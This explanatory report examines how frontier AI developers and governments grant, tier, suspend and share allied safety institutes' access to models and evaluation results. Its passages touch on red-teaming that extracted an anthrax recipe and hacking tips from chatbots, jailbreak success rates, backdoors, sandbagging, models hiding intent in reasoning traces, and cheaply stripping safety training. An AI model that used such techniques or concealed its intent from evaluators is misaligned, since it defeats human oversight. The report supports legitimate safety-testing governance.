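# How governments grant, limit and withdraw allied safety institutes' access to frontier AI models and evaluation results

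## What are allied AI safety institutes, and who controls their access?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak points in their safeguards. Its official title may include the word safety, security or standards, but the work is much the same. An institute is allied in relation to a given model if it belongs to a friendly country other than the one where the model's developer is based. For example, the UK AI Security Institute is an allied institute when it tests models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco, and the US government is the home government.

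Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. US companies build most of them. The frontier advances quickly, so an institute that had access to last year's best model still has to secure access to this year's.

### What a safety evaluation does

Evaluators test what a model can do and what a determined user can get out of it despite its safeguards. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article in The Indian Express, describes a test of a chatbot's safeguards at the UK institute. Four experts asked the chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same red team (staff who simulate attacks on a system)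 took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. According to the article, the institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

AI agents, which carry out long series of steps without a person prompting each one, are harder to evaluate. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher about to join the University of California, Berkeley, said in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) that older tests look only at the final outcome, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can pass such a test despite making a huge mistake along the way. To catch the mistake, an evaluator has to go through every step, which takes more time with the model than marking a list of answers. There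 is no standard process for this yet.

Pre-release access is access to a model before its developer releases it to customers. Testing at that stage matters more than testing later, mostly because the developer can still respond to the findings by retraining the model, strengthening the filters, restricting who gets it or withholding it. After release the developer can still patch the model, but by then anyone with bad intentions has had access to it for as long as the testers have. If the developer has published the weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can copy and run, it cannot recall them.

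Early access also gives governments more warning. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On those figures, a government that first learns of a dangerous hacking ability on release day has perhaps half a year before a comparable model is free to download, and each week of earlier access adds to that time. The institute measured only cyber abilities, and the gap in other fields could well be different.

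Anthropic, for example, announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute received the model for safety testing and released findings six days after the announcement, which security experts cited widely. Such testing does not guarantee that a model is safe. The Straits Times, in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, quoted a November 2026 letter in which the institute told the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The institute added that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

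### The British and American institutes

The British and US governments announced the two oldest institutes around the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. According to TIME, they wanted the technical capacity to evaluate cutting-edge models themselves. Until then they had largely relied on what the companies told them. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British institute, has said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

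The British AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its website advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits. This access is a working arrangement with companies. In a speech about AI risk on 30 November 2026, Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His wording suggests that the government cannot simply order a company to hand over its model.

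Jade Leung, who had helped set up the institute, stepped back as its chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair. The Cabinet Office announced the move in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

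The US body has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, but its name has changed twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Early in President Trump's second term, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Its scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Financial Express article *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

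CAISI has a small budget. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's article *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill to write the center into law would give it $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. The Associated Press put the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies that the British institute gets roughly $80 million a year.

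Other British funding figures measure different things. The £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing in the New York Times article cannot be a yearly sum if the Associated Press's ratio is right. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reported that an October 2026 package included £120 million for the institute. The £500 million that Burnham's office mentioned a month later also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

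The US center has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher took the job, and within days the White House asked him to resign. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the center still had no permanent leader.

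The same story reported that the center had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. It cited two anonymous former government officials, who said the center's officials had been asked to do so. An earlier Reuters item, published by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October), said the news site The Information had learned of a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the first story's term "informally" leaves unclear how much authority the White House office has over the center.

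Americans disagree about whether this is bad. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring prominence and perhaps more money. Allied institutes have a more practical problem, because their natural counterpart in Washington is a small technical office with an acting head, and the people who now decide what that office may do probably work elsewhere.

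### The international network

Governments joined these bodies into a network at a meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Later documents list the same members, but with the European Union in place of the European Commission. The United States was the first chair, as the standards body ANSI noted in *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

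In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain is its Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network still had this name and all ten members when it met in Seoul in 2026, as the British institute recorded in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

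The members share methods. In Seoul they completed their first joint guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make two evaluations comparable, elicit a model's best performance and log results. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each published a paper alongside it. The French paper covers testing when time, computing power, access and expertise are all limited, as they normally are for most members.

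Membership of the network does not by itself give an institute access to models. When Anthropic supplied Mythos for testing in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it, and eight other non-US members of the network did not.

### Who can open or close access

The developer is the first to control access, because it holds the model. Unless a law or contract requires otherwise, it decides whether an outside tester gets access, how early and for how long. The Associated Press pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit the access of the private evaluation firms they have been promoting and can dispense with those firms' evaluations. A government institute has more standing than a private firm, but it also needs the developer's permission if it has no legal power over the developer.

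A developer's home government can block access that the developer is willing to give. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, and in the autumn the UK institute lost its early access to US models and then regained it. Governments can also use milder means. White House officials told the US center to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, published in the Hindustan Times. Such an instruction needs no new law, and outsiders may never hear of it.

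An institute also depends on its own government, which pays the staff, sets the mandate and decides who else may benefit from the work. Burnham used this power on 30 November, when he opened the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. He can lend people and methods, but he has no authority to share an unreleased American model. The US center's own government is also the home government, so a White House decision can affect both the center's testing and its publications.

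An allied institute gets access only if the developer agrees, the developer's home government does not forbid it, and the institute's own government provides the means to use it. Any one of the three can end that access alone.

Australia, for example, recently created an AI Safety Institute but has no frontier developer of its own. Its government can hire testers and buy computers, but it cannot order a company in San Francisco to hand over an unreleased model, and it cannot grant an exemption from US export rules. If either the company or the US government declines, the Australian testers must wait for the public release. Australia can still cooperate with allies. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes a memorandum of understanding under which the two countries' institutes will share insights on AI capabilities, do joint research and exchange staff.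 Australia may learn something this way, but only as much as the British are free to pass on. Britain's position is a little stronger because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind's parent company is American.

### Access, support and results

Model access means being able to run the model. Testing support is whatever else a developer or partner supplies, including staff time, computing credit, documentation, tools and details of the safeguards. Evaluation results are what the testing produces, from an overall judgment down to scores, transcripts and methods.

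An institute can have one of these without the others. If it can query a model but has no information about the safeguards, its testers may not be able to tell whether the model failed to answer a question about nerve agents because it lacks the knowledge or because a filter blocked the answer. Those two findings have very different consequences. An institute can also receive results without access to the model, as the Australian institute would if the British one briefed it on a system it had never tested. Conversely, the US center kept evaluating models internally after officials told it to stop publishing its assessments.

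Access can also stop in two ways. Suspension stops it temporarily and leaves a route back, such as a condition to meet or a review on a fixed date. Revocation ends it, and an institute that wants to return has to negotiate afresh. An institute that has just lost its log-in may be unable to tell which has happened, because that depends on whether anyone has named a route back. Access returned after the restrictions of June 2026 and after the British loss that autumn, so in hindsight both look like suspensions. But a director has to decide in the first week, without knowing whether access will return, whether to keep a testing team waiting or give it other work.

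## In what ways can access to a model be graded?

An institute that can log in to a model may still lack most of what it needs to test it properly. Anyone defining an access tier must decide at least six things: how deep into the system the tester may go, how early access starts, how long it lasts, how many queries are allowed, which subjects may be tested, and how much help the tester gets. Two institutes with pre-release access may differ on all the other points.

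### How deep a tester can go

Researchers usually sort depth of access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view, including the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test findings. These labels are too coarse for a safety institute, because black-box access includes both the product anyone can buy and a version with its safeguards removed.

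The public product gives the shallowest access. A tester can see how it treats an ordinary user and try to get past its refusals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum an auditor should have, because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. But with only this access, a tester cannot find out what the model could do without its safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that the usual limits on how fast customers can send queries can prevent a tester from collecting enough runs for a statistically meaningful result.

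Safeguards-off access removes one or both of two layers of protection. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse, and can switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Testers can then measure what the model is able to do. By running the same tasks on the guarded version, they can also estimate how much protection the safeguards give. A safeguards-off score alone does not show what a member of the public could achieve. Even with safeguards off, testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they may miss a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers).

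Testers can learn more about why a model succeeded or failed from its internal signals. The most readable is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. It can show whether the model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because it decided not to help. But a model can leave things out of its trace, so a clean trace is only weak evidence of good intentions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model that states its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that omits it. Testers may also get log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word and let testers estimate the chance of a rare answer from a few runs, without waiting for it to appear. Activations, the numerical states inside the network, may help them spot sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test.

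With fine-tuning access, testers can train the model further on their own data. This matters most if customers will be able to fine-tune it too, because the institute then needs to know what a hostile customer could produce. According to Charnock and colleagues, fine-tuning access also gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. However, it makes it harder to tell whether the model already had an ability or gained it from the extra training.

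A tester who has the weights can read and change the model's internal states directly and retrain it towards any goal. Charnock and colleagues cite research on open models in which testers used such methods to find dangerous behaviour that others, working only with inputs and outputs, had missed. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model. Testers cannot answer every question even with the weights. To find out how much a model would help an amateur carry out an attack, for instance, researchers have to run a study with human participants.

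### Timing, duration, volume and subject

The issue was timing when the British institute lost its early access in autumn 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Earlier access is usually better, but developers keep changing a model until release, so the version an institute tested a month before may differ from the one customers get. A tester with early access also needs to see the final version.

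The length of the testing period affects what kind of test is possible. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks mostly use existing tools and find the obvious problems. They usually have no time to design a new test or rerun one that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, the British institute and the evaluation firm Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. How long access lasts after release also matters, because repeating an evaluation requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced by then.

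Volume is the number of queries a tester may send, and tests of agents need many. The British institute recently set OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network, with safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The median run of the older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At that rate, a hundred runs of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $43,000 and take almost six months one after another. To finish them in a week, a tester would have to run more than thirty at a time, and the developer would have to allow that much traffic.

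A tier can also limit which subjects an evaluator may examine. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to open its internal systems to four outside evaluators, each with its own brief. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. A narrow brief keeps sensitive material away from people who do not need it, but a team cleared only for cyber work will not notice an unexpected jump in a model's biological knowledge.

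A developer can partly offset a restriction on one dimension by allowing more on another. Evaluators who have only a week, for example, need fewer runs if they can see log-probabilities. But extra documents are of little use to a team with no time to read them. Charnock and colleagues do not think the dimensions are interchangeable. A backdoor is still very hard to find from outside, even for a tester who has the full training data.

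### What the developer supplies besides the model

Much of the support developers can give testers is information. Charnock and colleagues sort it into four kinds: the training data, how the developer set up the deployed system, the developer's own evaluations, and its safety measures. Developers can share each kind in more or less detail. For example, a company might give only a bare assurance about its own evaluations, as OpenAI did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A more open company would explain its methods and sample sizes, and a fully open one would hand over complete reports and transcripts.

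Details of the safeguards are especially useful, because testers who know how a filter works can aim at its weak points. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with known vulnerabilities and the scores the classifiers assign. Sharing these details also carries a risk for the developer, because they would help an attacker if they leaked.

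Third parties have had less access to developers' staff than to their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what third parties had received up to January 2026, as far as Brundage and colleagues knew. The list includes API testing (queries through the developer's programming interface), helpful-only models, reasoning traces, some private documents and company assurances, but only one staff interview. OpenAI's November agreements go much further. ITPro reports that the four evaluators will get model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, access to monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether they may inspect a checkpoint's weights or only query it. None of the four is a government institute, so the agreements give allied governments no access of their own.

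Computing credit is a simpler form of support. Each run costs several hundred dollars, so an institute with a small budget may be unable to afford thorough testing even if it has permission. If the developer pays, the institute can test more, but it then depends on the company for funding as well as for the model.

### An invented example: the model that refuses

In a hypothetical case, a model completes a harmful cyber task in 30% of runs with its safeguards off. The public version refuses 95% of requests for that task and attempts the other 5%. If refusals are random, a tester with access to only the public version will see success in 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% of runs. The chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent runs is 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 22%.

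If this tester sees no successes, she can conclude that the public version, asked the way she asked it, probably succeeds less than about 3% of the time (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). She can also report that it nearly always refuses. If she had seen even one success, she could have said that the model can do the task.

An evaluator who finds that a model with safeguards succeeds at a task in 1.5% of runs cannot conclude that it lacks the ability. A much weaker model that has no safeguards and attempts the task every time could have the same success rate. The difference matters to a government because if someone found a way past the first model's refusals, its success rate could rise twentyfold, to 30%, while the second model has no refusals to get past.

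She can do better by counting refusals separately from failures. Only about five of her 100 runs were real attempts, which is too few to judge the model's ability. A model with a 30% success rate fails five times in a row about 17% of the time. Those five may also be unrepresentative, because the model may have attempted the task only when her wording was mildest. Some refusals are hard to recognise, since a model can produce a deliberately poor attempt with no refusal message. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to read the transcripts of failed runs. It also advises them to record whether safeguards were on or off, run several trials of each item and report the uncertainty.

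More queries would help the tester a little. With 199 runs, she would have a 95% chance of at least one success, but so would an attacker who kept trying if the developer didn't catch them. With the safeguards off, she would have a 97% chance of seeing a success in ten runs, and with 100 she could estimate that version's success rate to within about nine percentage points. A tester with access only to the version without safeguards could instead overestimate what the public can do, reporting that they can carry out the attack 30% of the time.

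### RUSI's framework for secure access

Developers have security reasons for withholding deeper access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the fullest attempt to set these out. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published it in May 2026. The paper draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations, which together involved 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from government. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. Google supported the project.

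The framework covers only access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers. It excludes government regulators and law enforcement, and safety institutes also fall outside its scope. An allied government can therefore borrow from the framework but cannot assume that the ratings fit its own case.

Its central tool is the Access–Risk Matrix. The rows are kinds of access. The text refers to six kinds in one place and seven in another, but the printed matrix has eight. The columns are eight risks, including capability reconstruction (learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model), weaponisation (using the model to do real harm) and access persistence (a log-in that still works after the authorised period). A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means that the access helps the attacker but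 is not the main route, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks an unrated combination.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak or safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
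| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
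| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Permission to change the internals, which includes fine-tuning, has the most high risk ratings, because someone with it can plant a backdoor or remove the safety controls. Plain queries also carry risks. A competitor can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. A cap on queries helps protect the developer against this, but it also makes rare behaviour harder for an honest tester to find.

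The ratings are expert judgments that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real incidents they cite did not involve evaluators. In the closest case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the complete weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Their summary lists queries and evaluation data as the access types with the lowest overall risk, which does not quite match their matrix, where each has one high rating and configuration has none.

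The matrix is also less useful to a safety institute because it has no separate row for versions of a model with safeguards turned off. A stolen log-in for a helpful-only model is surely more dangerous than one for the public product, but both would come under queries and outputs.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that developers, evaluators and governments agree on common terms for access tiers. They should also develop shared security standards, under which evaluators request only the access a given test requires and that access expires on time. Finally, they should collect data on actual incidents and revise the matrix as the data comes in. RUSI's online summary of the paper puts another recommendation ahead of these, that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

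Common terms are necessary because the same access level can mean different things. Hurel and colleagues took three levels, AL1 to AL3, from Charnock and colleagues but define them differently. Charnock and colleagues put helpful-only models, raw reasoning traces and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in AL1, the lowest level. Hurel and colleagues move raw traces and system prompts up to AL2 and describe AL1 as outputs plus basic documentation. An agreement for "AL1 access" could therefore give an institute a model with its safeguards off, or little more than the public product.

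### Should access narrow as models become more capable?

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, September 2026) proposes grading access by dividing AI systems into three tiers. Anyone may use Tier 1 systems, which are deliberately limited and meant for learning. Tier 2 is for research and development, and users must identify themselves as capability rises. Tier 3 contains the frontier models, which only vetted organisations may use. Their use is logged, and the weights are not released publicly.

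A regulator would rate each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and usage and safety. The highest of the four ratings sets the tier. Toh and Jain then express access as a number X between 0 (nobody) and 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously), and require that X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). The limit B may not rise as capability (C), autonomy (A) or the consequences of failure (D) increase, and it may not fall as demonstrated safety (S) improves. B is zero at the highest capability that Toh and Jain would permit anyone to build.

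A government that applied this rule to safety testers would do harm, because testers need the deepest access to the most capable models, where a missed ability would do the most damage. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update and AL3, with full access to the internals, for a large jump in capability on which a release decision depends. A model's unproven safety is as good a reason to give testers deeper access as it is to keep the public out.

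Toh and Jain mostly avoid the conflict because their principle concerns the breadth of access (how many people get the model and on what conditions) and does not limit how deeply any one of them may examine it. They also require structured access for auditors and red teams in both Tier 2 and Tier 3, and call it a "cross-cutting access class". So a frontier model could have few users while its testers had very deep access.

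However, a regulator using the formula alone could not account for the exception for auditors, because X is a single number with no term for who has access or how deep it goes. Another problem is that someone would have to test a model in depth before anyone could assign it a tier, because Toh and Jain want dangerous-capability evaluations to carry the most weight in separating Tier 2 from Tier 3. Their evidence on open models also supports testing with safeguards off. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. If a model's weights are public or stolen, a score with safeguards on is a poor measure of the capabilities an attacker would have.

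Governments still have a reason to keep the number of testers small. Each additional team with deep access increases the risk that a model or details of its weaknesses will leak, and a leak does more damage when the model is more capable. A government could accept that testers need deep access and still want only one or two institutes to have it.

Toh and Jain expect national institutes to run the tiers within their own jurisdictions and to coordinate across borders. They do not settle whether an institute in London counts as an auditor or a foreign user of a model built in San Francisco. As models become more capable, an auditor would need deeper access, but a foreign user would find access harder to get.

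## Which evaluation results can be shared, and with whom?

An institute that cannot test a model can still learn about it from the findings of an institute that has. Findings are easy to copy, and reading them requires no log-in or computing budget. But the material from a single evaluation varies widely in sensitivity, so a government that treats it all alike will either expose something dangerous or withhold something harmless.

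In autumn 2025, for example, the US center tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the most secure of them responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used "a common jailbreaking technique" (a way to get around a model's refusals). The US models responded to 8%. A ministry can use those two numbers to decide whether its staff should work with DeepSeek. An attacker learns little from them, because NIST did not name the technique in its announcement.

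The transcripts behind such a score would show an attacker the exact wording that worked. If the model were unreleased, they might also contain reasoning traces that a competitor could use to train a copy, or filter details that the developer had disclosed in confidence. Test methods are also risky to share, because testers often have to work out how to draw a dangerous ability out of a model, and a criminal could follow the same steps.

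But too little detail can mislead an ally. A low success rate means little without the model version and the state of the safeguards, as in the earlier example of the model that refuses.

### Thurnherr's framework

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (an AISI is an AI safety institute), Thurnherr (2025) tentatively proposed a way to sort this material. Thurnherr was the only author and did the research during a 2024 summer fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

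An institute starts by asking whether sharing a piece of information would do any good. It might build trust between members of the network, add to their capacity or help them agree on what the risks are. If so, the institute applies two tests:

- **Commercial test:** Is the information proprietary or otherwise sensitive for a company?
- **Security test:** If it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or harm national security?

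The answer to each test can be yes, no or unclear. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information with the whole network by default. If either answer is yes, it should not, although it might still tell a particular trusted ally. Otherwise, the institute should decide case by case, according to its domestic priorities.

| Category | Default | What Thurnherr puts in it |
|---|---|---|
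| "No brainers" | Share with the network | Lessons on running an institute, research agendas, standards for evaluation and risk management, evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area" | Decide case by case | Preliminary research, risk estimates and capability forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, results of post-release tests, results of pre-release tests once the model is out |
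| "High trust" | Keep from the network, perhaps share bilaterally | Results of pre-release tests while the model is still unreleased, pre-release access itself, weights and other proprietary information, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The same results therefore change category when the model is released. Before release, competitors could learn from a leak what is coming, and the developer might blame the institute and stop cooperating. After release, competitors can test the model themselves. Thurnherr still places the results in the gray area then, because a developer may object if an institute shares detailed findings without asking.

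Under this framework, a network member with no bilateral arrangement would normally learn of a model's dangerous hacking ability at the same time as people who could misuse it.

### Problems with the framework

Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad. "Evaluation results" covers both a single percentage and a thousand pages of transcripts, and she recommends that later researchers subdivide the category.

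Releasing a model lowers the commercial risk of sharing evaluation results but can raise the security risk. A prompt that defeats the model's filter is of little use to outsiders before release, because they cannot reach the model, but it is useful to them from release until the developer fixes the flaw. An institute may therefore have more reason to be cautious about sharing that kind of finding after release than before it.

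A model may also have no single release date. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations but not to the public, and Thurnherr's framework does not settle whether results from such a model count as pre-release or post-release.

In her commercial test, Thurnherr assumes that institutes need the goodwill of companies. An institute that can't compel a developer has to avoid annoying it, though she notes that this would matter less if governments gave their institutes such powers. The assumption was reasonable in 2025. But in 2026 the US center's main obstacle was the White House, which stopped the center's public reports while OpenAI was lobbying for it to have a larger role. Thurnherr uses domestic priorities only to settle the gray area, but in practice a government can also block what she considers safe to share.

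She also treats the British and American institutes as being in similar positions because both countries have frontier developers. But the British institute may need permission from an American developer, and perhaps from the US government, before sharing results about that developer's model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, has proposed a more cautious default. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the results of biological-risk tests into three tiers: some for the public, some for trusted experts only and some that stay private. Information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it is safe. In unclear cases the Forum would not widen access, while Thurnherr would at least consider it. The Forum also worries about "attention hazards", meaning that a report may draw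 bad actors to a route they had not thought of. Thurnherr makes a similar point about leaked results, so even a bare score can be harmful.

### One cyber report in four versions

An institute can avoid much of the difficulty by dividing a report into parts before deciding who gets each one. Suppose its testers try an unreleased model on 40 hacking tasks. The model completes 12 with safeguards off and two with them on, one of those two because a tester found wording that the filter missed. The developer has also explained in confidence how the filter scores each request.

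The **public summary** could state that the model is better at hacking than its predecessor, that the safeguards stop most attempts, and that the developer has fixed a weakness. It would pass both of Thurnherr's tests after release. Before then, it would fail the commercial test because rivals would want to know that a stronger model is coming, so the institute should wait until release unless the developer agrees to earlier publication.

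Network members would get the scores of 12 out of 40 and 2 out of 40, along with the number of runs, the model version, the state of the safeguards and the uncertainty. They could compare these results with their own tests of other models. Sharing the scores after the model's release is a gray-area decision, but the case for it looks good. A breakdown by task would need more care, because it could show an attacker which stage of a break-in to use the model for.

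**A bilateral partner would also get the methods**, meaning the tasks, tools, prompting strategy and scoring rules, so that it could repeat the evaluation. The institute wrote these, so they contain few company secrets, but a leak could help someone misuse this model or another. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and most members could not repeat the safeguards-off test because they have no access to that version of the model. A partner without access could still use the methods on open-weight models.

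**The transcripts would stay at home**, along with the details of the filter. They fail both tests.

Writing the four versions and checking that the shorter ones do not reveal what is in the longer ones could take a small team a good deal of time. Thurnherr mentions wasted staff time as a drawback of sharing but leaves it out of her framework. She also leaves out the danger of a "monoculture", in which institutes rely so much on one another's methods that they all miss the same things. The partner in this example should therefore also run some tests of its own design.

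US intelligence agencies already divide reports in this way. *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, requires a marking on every paragraph. Authors who restrict a report must also separate sources and methods from the substance where appropriate, for instance with a "tearline" that marks off a part written for wider release.

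### Rules that travel with the results

A label shows each recipient how far the information may be shared, but it cannot be used to recover a file that someone has already copied. Under originator control, the strictest common rule, recipients may pass information on only with the consent of the body that produced it.

American agencies use the marking ORCON, short for "originator controlled", to limit how recipients share intelligence. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls: Originator Control* lets recipients share marked material within their own organisation and with their headquarters, but requires the originator's advance permission for any further sharing. The marking can cover cybersecurity vulnerability assessments, which are close to what a safety institute produces. However, ODNI allows it only on classified national intelligence, so an unclassified evaluation score from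 the US center could not carry it. Two institutes that wanted the same protection would have to write the permission requirement into their agreement.

Originator control (ORCON) also slows sharing. An originating agency has three days to review a request, which it can generally extend to seven, or 24 hours if the request is urgent. A seven-day wait would have been longer than the British institute's entire test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a 2006 note published in The Intercept's *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018), the US National Security Agency attributed a 75% increase in the dissemination of some counterterrorism intelligence to avoiding ORCON. This is the agency's account of its own project, but such a large increase suggests that the marking had kept useful material from many readers.

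Unclassified results could be labelled under the Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity teams use to tell one another how widely a warning may be shared. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of such teams, maintains the standard. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four labels and a stricter form of one of them, and they fit the cyber report fairly well.

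| Label | Who may receive the information | Use for the cyber report |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Public summary |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Scores for network members |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Methods, if the partner must brief others |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation only | Methods |
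| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | A transcript shown to one named official |

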